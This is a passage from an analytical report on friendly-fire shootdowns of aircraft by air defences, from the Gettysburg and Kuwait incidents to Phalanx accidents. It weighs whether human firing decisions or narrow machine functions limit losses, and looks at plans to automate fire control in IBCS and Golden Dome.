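By the time the jets came back, the crew had also lost most of their ways of recognising them. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had been down for about three hours that evening, Air Force Times reports, and the ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. The control room changed shifts while the jets were returning, and according to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, and they restored it shortly before they fired. The radar plane overhead had problems with its radar.

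People on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. When Super Hornets appeared on the screens as "unknown" contacts, the team took them for cruise missiles.

### A block that depended on a reply

Aegis has an automatic safeguard against shooting down friendly aircraft. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before launching any missile, the system queries the target in Mode 5, a newer encrypted IFF mode, and it won't fire if it receives a correct friendly reply.

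Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources. They told him that three kinds of message kept getting stuck in the ship's computer: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and reports from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. One operator received a friendly reply from the first jet, though. The crew then cut back the radar for the helicopter and lost the track, and when the jet reappeared somebody labelled it "Vampire", the code word for an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message never got through.

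The Navy has confirmed the outline of this account but not its details. An officer told reporters that Aegis ships had a software problem in how their systems exchanged IFF data and that it was "not just a cruiser issue", according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis faults. Scharre worried about this sort of flaw, which is shared by every copy of a system.

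If Eyer is right, the Mode 5 check also had a weakness in its logic. The weapon can fire unless a friendly reply blocks it, so a lost message permits the shot. With a lock like the one that might have saved PS752, losing a message would prevent the shot.

That night's orders made a missing reply more dangerous. Eyer writes that ships under attack are expected to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is close to what the US Army calls "weapons free". But a stricter status might not have helped, because the crew had decided that the jets were missiles rather than leaving them as "unknown".

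### Two launches and almost five minutes

The first jet was a tanker coming in to land. Its two crew members saw a missile leave the Gettysburg at about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time and assumed it was chasing a drone. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

About a minute later, the cruiser launched a second missile at another jet, which had recently refuelled from the tanker. The jet's crew had just watched the tanker explode. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile corrected its course to follow the jet, but its motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind.

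Meanwhile, someone had called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. Word spread that the Gettysburg might be firing on its own side. Air Force Times, citing the investigation, reports that the battle watch captain, who could stop an engagement on the admiral's behalf, still gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. Calls for a ceasefire went unheard or were ignored, according to TWZ.

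The strike group's staff did not have to approve the shots. The Gettysburg's captain was also the group's air defence commander. Eyer explains that the admiral supervised him through "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts on his own judgment unless a superior objects. The admiral's staff were therefore in much the same position as a Patriot operator in automatic mode. Hawley's doubts about people who monitor machines also seem to apply to people who monitor other people.

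Investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). That criticism is a little harsh, because his staff had only about a minute, but their silence over the next four minutes is harder to excuse. Something other than the order to stop must have ended the firing, because the cruiser fired only two missiles. At one a minute, it would have fired five or six before the order came.

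### Why was the third jet spared?

News accounts of the investigation agree that the crew targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire, and none explains why. The Navy redacted this investigation more heavily than the three others it released about the same deployment, so the explanation may be in the redacted text.

The jet may have landed or flown out of reach before the crew were ready. Or somebody aboard the Gettysburg may have heard the radio call, recognised the aircraft or begun to wonder why so many supposed cruise missiles were heading for the carrier's landing path. The strike group's order probably came too late to have made the difference. The cruiser wasn't out of missiles, since ships of its class carry dozens.

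The last possibility would be good evidence that human firing decisions limit the damage. Investigators treated both launches as the captain's decisions, and an Aegis crew normally has to complete several steps before a missile leaves the ship, so the third jet survived at least partly because nobody completed those steps. Hesitating out of doubt about the target is a real safeguard, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the crew did that or was just slow and still working through the procedure when the target disappeared.

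It is also unclear how the second jet escaped. The New York Sun (2025) asked soon afterwards whether the Gettysburg had sent the missile an abort order, but thought it might equally have been "brilliant or lucky piloting". The Washington Times writes that the missile "deactivated before impact". If the crew did abort it, they corrected their own mistake within seconds, which no crew managed in the four core cases. More likely, the missile ran out of energy while the jet was accelerating away. The airmen saw its motor burn out and the missile explode in the water, and the fuller accounts of the investigation mention no abort.

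The Aviationist puts the miss at about 100 feet. The number of aircraft hit therefore stayed at one by a very small margin, and probably not because of any safeguard that a commander, operator or designer had put in place to protect friendly aircraft.

### Who had real control aboard the Gettysburg?

The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it.

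This counts against the view that human control was nominal, though not decisively. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a label on a screen and perhaps a minute to decide. Investigators quoted by Task & Purpose said that people on the Gettysburg and elsewhere in the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". If that is right, the captain made a real choice and could have made a better one. But a crew that doesn't know its IFF is broken will read a missing reply as a sign of danger, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology.

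In two cases, somebody outside the firing ship also had the right answer, but it made no difference. Eyer says that people on the carrier knew all along that the jet was friendly. One of them announced it on the air defence circuit, but she wasn't persistent or forceful enough to be heard over the noise. In 1988, Commander Carlson of the Sides kept quiet because he assumed the Vincennes knew better.

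The narrow-function view fits this case less well. The Gettysburg had the same fixed job as any other Aegis cruiser, yet its crew engaged two friendly aircraft and targeted a third within a few minutes. The view's strong form holds only if misidentifications are rare and independent of one another. Here they were not independent, because the broken IFF, the unreliable data link and the belief that everyone had landed made every returning jet look suspicious.

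The New York Sun reported in January 2025 that the Gettysburg had lost its role as air defence commander to a destroyer, but this change came only after the damage. The Air Force had restricted Patriot in a similar way in 2003, after the second shootdown. The Gettysburg's captain left his post in January 2025, although the redacted report doesn't make clear whether the Navy removed him for the mistake or his normal tour had ended. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Some airmen from the squadron were so angry about what they saw as a lack of accountability that they shared their accounts with colleagues. A third party then posted the accounts on social media.

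### Three jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six airmen ejected and survived. It is the only incident discussed here in which more than one aircraft was lost, but a count of deaths would rank it below the loss of a single Tornado.

US Central Command announced that "Kuwaiti air defences" had mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (Jennings, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). It did not name the weapon in the announcement, though many readers would assume it meant ground-based missiles.

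Press reports soon pointed to a pilot instead. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises reports from Air & Space Forces Magazine and The Wall Street Journal. Their sources said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones, and that surface-based systems were no longer the main suspect. The sources were anonymous, and officials had not confirmed the preliminary information they relied on. The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, because a country's fighters are part of its air defences in the broad sense.

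Later coverage hasn't settled the matter. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still describes the losses simply as Kuwaiti friendly fire. (One of the pilots was shot down again about a month later, this time by an Iranian missile.)

If the press reports are right, one pilot shot down three friendly aircraft, and no automated battery chose any of the targets. That would mean a human firing decision is not always enough to stop a mistake from being repeated. One person can make the same error three times, so Scharre's argument that different people seldom make the same error doesn't apply here. If the pilot believed the aircraft were hostile, each hit would have looked like a success and given him no reason to stop.

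No published account gives the time between the launches. A pilot who fires three missiles in ten seconds has in effect made one decision. But if a minute or two passed between shots, he had time to look again or ask a controller, and his failure to stop counts more against the human-decision view.

If one ground battery in automatic mode caused all three losses, they would be the longest run of mistaken shots by such a system in this record, and strong evidence that giving a system a narrow function doesn't limit the harm it can do. If operators approved each shot, the losses would support critics who regard such approval as a habit. Until an official finding identifies who fired, the Kuwait incident isn't evidence for or against any particular view of automated systems, but it does show that a mistaken attack can bring down several aircraft.

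Aircrews have also continued to misidentify their own side. In the most recent case, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

### A drone saved by a malfunction

In February 2024, ten months before the Gettysburg incident, a German frigate in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. The missiles never reached the drone because the frigate's radar malfunctioned, according to a Business Insider article republished by Ubiratã Online.

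The missiles missed the Reaper, which had nobody aboard, so no aircraft was lost and nobody died. A tally of wrecks or deaths would therefore leave the incident out, even though the crew made the same basic mistake as the others and launched missiles. Physical failure ended the engagement, but it should not count as a safeguard, because the same fault would have spared an enemy drone, and technical faults helped cause the shooting on the Gettysburg.

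### A fault in the target or a fault in the shooter

Some mistakes may end at a single aircraft because the fault that endangers it does not affect the others. In March 2003, two Tornados were returning to the same base when a Patriot battery shot down the second, while the leading jet landed safely (CAPSS, 2026). British investigators found that the second jet's transponder had failed. If the leader's was working, it could answer the query that its wingman could not.

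The faults on the Gettysburg were mostly on the shooter's side, so they persisted from one jet to the next. In the formula, *q* is low when the target's equipment has failed and much higher when the shooter's equipment or beliefs are wrong. The misaligned radar near Tehran was a fault on the shooter's side, so it matters whether the crew really had seen earlier airliners and let them pass. The interference that may have put false missiles on several Patriot screens in 2003 was also a shooter-side fault.

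The clearest account of people preventing a second mistaken shootdown also comes from that year. Just after Patriots destroyed an F/A-18, officers at another battery held fire on its wingman, according to anonymous sources. For most of the other incidents, the record shows who fired but not what would have happened if another aircraft had appeared. In the table, "engaged" means that a person or an automated system fired at the target.

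| Incident | Who or what fired | Targets engaged | Targets hit | What ended the firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, July 1988 | The crew, on the captain's decision | 1 | 1 | The airliner was destroyed; unknown whether another track would have drawn fire |
| Patriot and Tornado, March 2003 | Probably the crew; mode unknown | 1 | 1 | Unknown that night; a standby order followed |
| Patriot and F-16, March 2003 | Nobody; the radar only locked on | 0 | 0 | The F-16's pilot hit the radar; unknown whether the battery could have fired |
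| Patriot and F/A-18, April 2003 | The computer, by Hawley's account; the official summary suggests a decision to launch | 1 | 1 | Officers at another battery reportedly held fire on the wingman; the Air Force then barred firing without its permission |
| Tor-M1 and flight PS752, January 2020 | The operator, by Iran's account | 1 | 1 | The airliner crashed; unknown whether the crew saw another target |
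| German frigate and US drone, February 2024 | The frigate; unknown who decided | 1 | 0 | A radar malfunction |
| Gettysburg, December 2024 | The crew, on the captain's decision | 2 | 1 | Unknown; the strike group gave no order for almost five minutes |
| Kuwait, March 2026 | Disputed: "air defences" in the official statement, one fighter pilot in press reports | 3 | 3 | Unknown |

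## What the same machines might do with wider authority

In most of the incidents so far, a person chose to fire or had a chance to refuse. The three views differ most over what would happen if a battery with the same narrow job were allowed to fire at any aircraft without human approval. People who hold the strong form of the narrow-function view expect the damage to stay small even then, while those who credit orders and operators with limiting past damage expect it to grow.

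Armed forces have seldom given air defences wider authority. The nearest examples are three accidents with anti-aircraft guns, and a machine seems to have picked the target by itself in only one of them.

### The gun that hit a battleship

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces, with the frigate Jarrett two or three miles away. The Missouri released chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that draw missiles away from a ship. The Jarrett's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for close defence, was in automatic engagement mode and fired a burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri, according to the Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

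Somebody had put the gun in automatic mode, but no account mentions anyone choosing to fire at the chaff. It is less clear whether the gun was faulty. The Department of Defense wrote that it "malfunctioned", and in an earlier version of the report called the event an "anomaly", without explaining either word. The department also wrote that the gun fired during a real attack, in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi missile.

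*Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* (Parken, 2023) places the incident later that day, during a false alarm. In this account, the crew of another British ship had seen smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, and warned that a missile was probably coming. This version is more detailed, and film shot aboard the Missouri shows two separate alarms. If it is right, there was no enemy missile in the air, and the gun may have worked as designed but fired at the wrong object.

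Neither account explains why the gun stopped after one burst. The damage was small because most of the rounds had lost so much energy over the distance that they bounced off. The gun's narrow function didn't fully control what it hit, because it fired at something in the air and the rounds flew on to a ship. The blog Navy Matters (2016) quotes an account of a worse case, in which a Phalanx on the USS El Paso hit a drone and fired at it again as it fell, and the rounds killed an officer on the USS Iwo Jima.

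### Two accidents that people first blamed on machines

In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack jet that was towing a target for the ship to practise on. Both airmen ejected. A Japanese navy official suspected mechanical trouble in the gun, The Spokesman-Review reported at the time. Japan's investigators later blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered fire before anyone had contacted the jet to confirm its position, and the captain, who had missed the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

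So a person did decide to fire, although he meant to hit the towed target. The published accounts don't give the gun's mode, so it is unclear whether the crew or the gun's own radar targeted the jet. Newdick (2021), in *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, reports that American officials put the length of the tow cable at 2.5 miles, while a Japanese official put it at 100 metres. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been about 25 seconds behind it on the longer cable and about half a second behind on the shorter one. An order given too early explains the accident more easily if the cable was long, because the jet would have come within range well before the target.

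The gun fired 50 rounds a second, and the jet caught fire and crashed. No order to stop appears in any account. Japan then suspended the use of live ammunition in exercises.

The third accident was the deadliest and involved the least automation. On 12 October 2007 a South African battery of eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns was practising at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. One gun jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and fired along the line of guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

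Lekota, the defence minister, said in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007) that the guns were set to manual and aimed at targets on the ground. In that mode the crew points the barrels and clamps them in place. The gunners had chosen to fire, but no person or computer had chosen the neighbouring guns as a target.

Some commentators suspected a software glitch, but a board of inquiry found that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police also ruled out software and human negligence. However, a defence computing expert told Engelbrecht that somebody had probably left out the end-stops that keep a gun from swinging outside a set arc, which would make people partly to blame.

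Early reports also conflict about what ended the firing. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described an officer trying and failing to stop the gun as it emptied its magazines of hundreds of shells. Lekota said it fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. If he was right, the burst ended before anyone could have reacted.

This accident shows how a fault can lie hidden in many copies of a weapon, though it can't show what happens when a computer chooses targets. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, and a pin had already failed on a similar gun abroad. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa about the earlier failure. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired at least 500 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble.

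### A hypothetical war with 41,000 possible targets

One burst at a cloud of chaff is very little evidence about long-range missiles in automatic mode, so the rest has to come from arithmetic. The following example is hypothetical. Suppose that every Patriot battery in the 2003 Iraq war had run in automatic mode against all kinds of target, and that each of the 41,000 coalition flights had been eligible to draw fire:

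*mistaken engagements = flights × chance of a mistake per flight*

If the chance of firing on a friendly aircraft were one in 10,000, the force would fire on about four. At one in 1,000, it would fire on about 41. The actual rate was roughly one in 20,000, but Patriot then had no general role against aircraft.

Nobody knows how far wider authority would have raised the rate of mistaken shootdowns. If friendly aircraft failed to give a valid IFF reply on one flight in 50, and one in 20 of those aircraft also seemed to be attacking, both would happen on one flight in 1,000. If only one in 200 seemed to be attacking, the figure would be one in 10,000. A modest change in how the programmers define an attack would therefore change the number of aircraft meeting both conditions in about 41,000 flights from four to 41.

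The number of deaths would depend on how many people were aboard each aircraft. If the missiles destroyed 41 fighters carrying one or two people each, and nobody ejected, between 41 and 82 people would die. If they destroyed 41 airliners carrying as many people as flight PS752, about 7,200 would die.

Missile stocks would hardly limit mistakes spread across the force. Sixty full batteries would have 1,920 PAC-2 missiles, and firing two at each of 41 aircraft would use about 4 percent of them. Stocks would matter more if the fault were in one battery. If it mistook every passing aircraft for a missile, it would run out after 16 targets, and the soldiers reloading its launchers might question the firings.

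Shared software makes the number of losses much harder to predict. At the lower rate, a war brings four losses on average. If the mistakes are independent, about four wars in five would bring between two and six losses. If instead all the batteries share a fault that has a one-in-ten chance of causing 41 losses in any war and otherwise causes none, the average is about the same, but there is a 73 percent chance of fighting three wars in a row without a loss. Commanders with that record would probably think the system was safe, much as South African gunners had reason to trust their guns before October 2007.

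The losses also depend on how quickly somebody notices. The 41,000 flights took place over about 30 days, or 57 an hour. If they had been spread evenly, the average number of aircraft fired on before commanders switched off automatic mode would have been:

| Chance of a mistake per flight | After one hour | After one day | After ten days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 4 |
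| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.4 | 14 | 41 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6 | 14 | 137 | 410 |

The bottom right corner is unrealistic because, at one mistake in 100 flights, the force would fire on a friendly aircraft about every two hours, and commanders would surely act within a day. The problem in the top row would be harder to notice, because there would be only one mistake a week. Each might have a plausible explanation, such as a broken transponder, and the battery's screens would show that it had destroyed a missile. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were ten days apart.

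If commanders always stopped automatic fire after the third loss, the total would be about three at any of these rates, unless more aircraft were shot down before commanders learned of the first three. That could happen when aircraft return together. A battery that mistook a group of 20 jets for missiles could fire at 16 of them before anyone at headquarters worked out why they were missing. On the night the Gettysburg fired at its own carrier's jets, the strike group took almost five minutes to order a stop.

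The example probably overstates the danger, because many of the 41,000 flights never came near a Patriot. Pilots would also adapt after the first losses by avoiding the batteries or, like the F-16 pilot in 2003, attacking them. But the mix of missiles and aircraft is plausible, since the Defense Science Board expected Patriot to fight both at the same time in future wars.

### One network, many batteries

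The calculation treats each battery as a separate shooter, but the US Army is connecting them. Its Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) links radars and launchers of different types in one network. Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, describes the principle as "any sensor, best weapon". The system combines the radar data into a single picture of the sky, and a launcher can use a track from another unit's radar. Poland already has the system, and the US Army plans to send it to its commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight* (2025), a manufacturer's announcement.

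A network like this could have prevented both 2003 shootdowns, because a different kind of radar, scanning from another direction, might have shown a jet.

The benefit of combining sources depends on how independent they are. If three radars each mislabel one aircraft in 100 and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in a million. But if the software that combines their data has a fault that mislabels one aircraft in 10,000, it will cause 100 times as many false labels as simultaneous errors by all three radars. Every crew on the network will also see the same false label, so a neighbouring battery can no longer provide an independent check.

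A network also weakens the physical limits, because when one battery runs out of missiles, the network can assign the next target to another launcher within reach. Sixty batteries with enough missiles for 16 targets each could in theory engage at most 960 targets.

IBCS may also be used to attack targets on the ground. Williams, technical director of the Army's project office for the system, writes that tests have included a prototype link to long-range weapons that hit such targets. When a sensor detects an enemy launch, the network works out where it came from and passes the location to offensive and defensive units "for automated engagement or rapid-human decision". He doesn't specify which would apply to an attack on a ground target.

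A false missile track can have a false launch point. In 2003 the track that led to the F/A-18 loss appeared to start somewhere in Iraq. If the air defence system were linked to a rocket launcher, a similar error could send a missile at a friendly jet and a rocket at whatever stood at the supposed launch site. The system's narrow function would then no longer limit even the kind of harm, because the error could also trigger a weapon with a different job.

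### How much are commanders delegating?

The most ambitious plans are for Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield for the United States, which would include interceptors in orbit. Its programme manager, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the shield's control system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated.

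Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but ask who would move that slider, and which shots the system would then take or refuse by itself. An enemy might also learn what moves it. They think a large attack would leave no time for a person to decide on each shot from orbit, so people would have to write and rehearse the rules beforehand. By their reading, the contracts so far pay for interceptors, satellites and launches, but not for those rules.

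Guetlein's slider would change engagement authority without changing the hardware. It would also introduce automatic fire when crews are most afraid and the sky is most confusing, as it was over Tehran in January 2020.

The Army has described the delegation in more detail. In Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), Major General Frank Lozano, who ran its missile programmes, said that he wanted more AI in fire control so that fewer soldiers would be needed. His plan for IBCS had these steps:

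1. List what human operators do at each terminal.
2. Identify the data that leads them to act.
3. Write down how they get from the data to a decision.
4. Program AI software to make the same decision.
5. Set "trigger points" at which the software must hand the decision back to a person.

The last step, returning a case to a human, is the main safeguard, but it works only if the software can detect cases it can't judge reliably. In 2003 the Patriot computer did not register the Tornado as uncertain, because the aircraft met its definition of an anti-radiation missile. A trigger based on the type of target would also have failed, because the computer had the type wrong. A better trigger might return any case to a human if two sources disagreed or an airliner was due nearby.

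Lozano also wanted to replace the launchers, which have crews of two or three, with containers or silos that soldiers might visit every couple of weeks. Nobody would then be close enough to disable a faulty launcher by hand.

Contractors go further than the generals. An executive at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that sells AI to the Pentagon, described a move from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop", Defense One (2025) reported. SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025) quoted a colleague who called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said that "full auto mode" might sometimes be necessary.

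The first large Golden Dome tests checked the control software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The Pentagon is also looking for AI to help identify threats, according to Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Most of the mistaken shootdowns began at the identification step. Guetlein's control system will be a "glue layer" on top of the existing ones, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*. A fault in it could therefore affect many kinds of weapon at once.

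But these are tests and plans. None of the officials described a system that now shoots at crewed aircraft without a person's approval.

Defending against a mass drone attack can mean delegating the order of targets to a machine. A laser can engage only one drone at a time and needs several seconds for each, so the order matters a great deal. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that the published specification of one such laser, Firefly, covers what it can detect, track and defeat, but not what it should engage first. The control system above it sets that order. Automatic fire is easier to justify here than against crewed aircraft because a friendly drone has nobody aboard, though stray rounds or the shooting down of a misidentified light aircraft could still kill people.

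### When a shootdown widens a war

None of the four core shootdowns started a new war, but limiting a machine to a narrow function doesn't prevent a government from retaliating. Even a small risk of escalation could outweigh the direct losses. To use invented figures, if one mistaken shootdown in 1,000 led to a war that killed 100,000 people, that would add an average of 100 deaths per mistake, far more than the one or two people in a fighter.

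People have always decided how to retaliate, usually with hours or days to find out what happened. A network that passes a launch point straight to offensive weapons could cut that time to minutes. If both sides had such networks, a false track on one side could produce a real launch, which the other side's sensors would correctly detect as an attack.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters of automated defences can answer that these losses would still be far below a catastrophe. Even the loss of 41 jets would kill few people compared with a major war, and commanders would have many chances to stop the firing. Losses could reach the theoretical limit of 960 targets only if commanders kept sending aircraft past batteries that were shooting them down. This is a good argument about direct losses, but it is weaker where airliners are in range, and it doesn't address escalation.

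They can also point to people who died because a defence did not fire. When two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark in May 1987, its Phalanx was in standby mode, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. A lookout had reported an incoming missile, but the report didn't reach the officer who needed it. Thirty-seven sailors died. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40, Gopalaswamy and Dant write.

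Automatic mode might not have saved either group, since a gun can miss and a computer might have mistaken the attack drone for the friendly one. But almost any commander would accept losing a friendly drone with nobody aboard to save three soldiers.

Both attacks came from uncrewed weapons, so neither is a reason to let a computer fire at crewed aircraft. Commanders could allow automatic fire at missiles and drones and require human approval for everything else, but a similar rule didn't prevent the shootdown of the two mislabelled jets in 2003.
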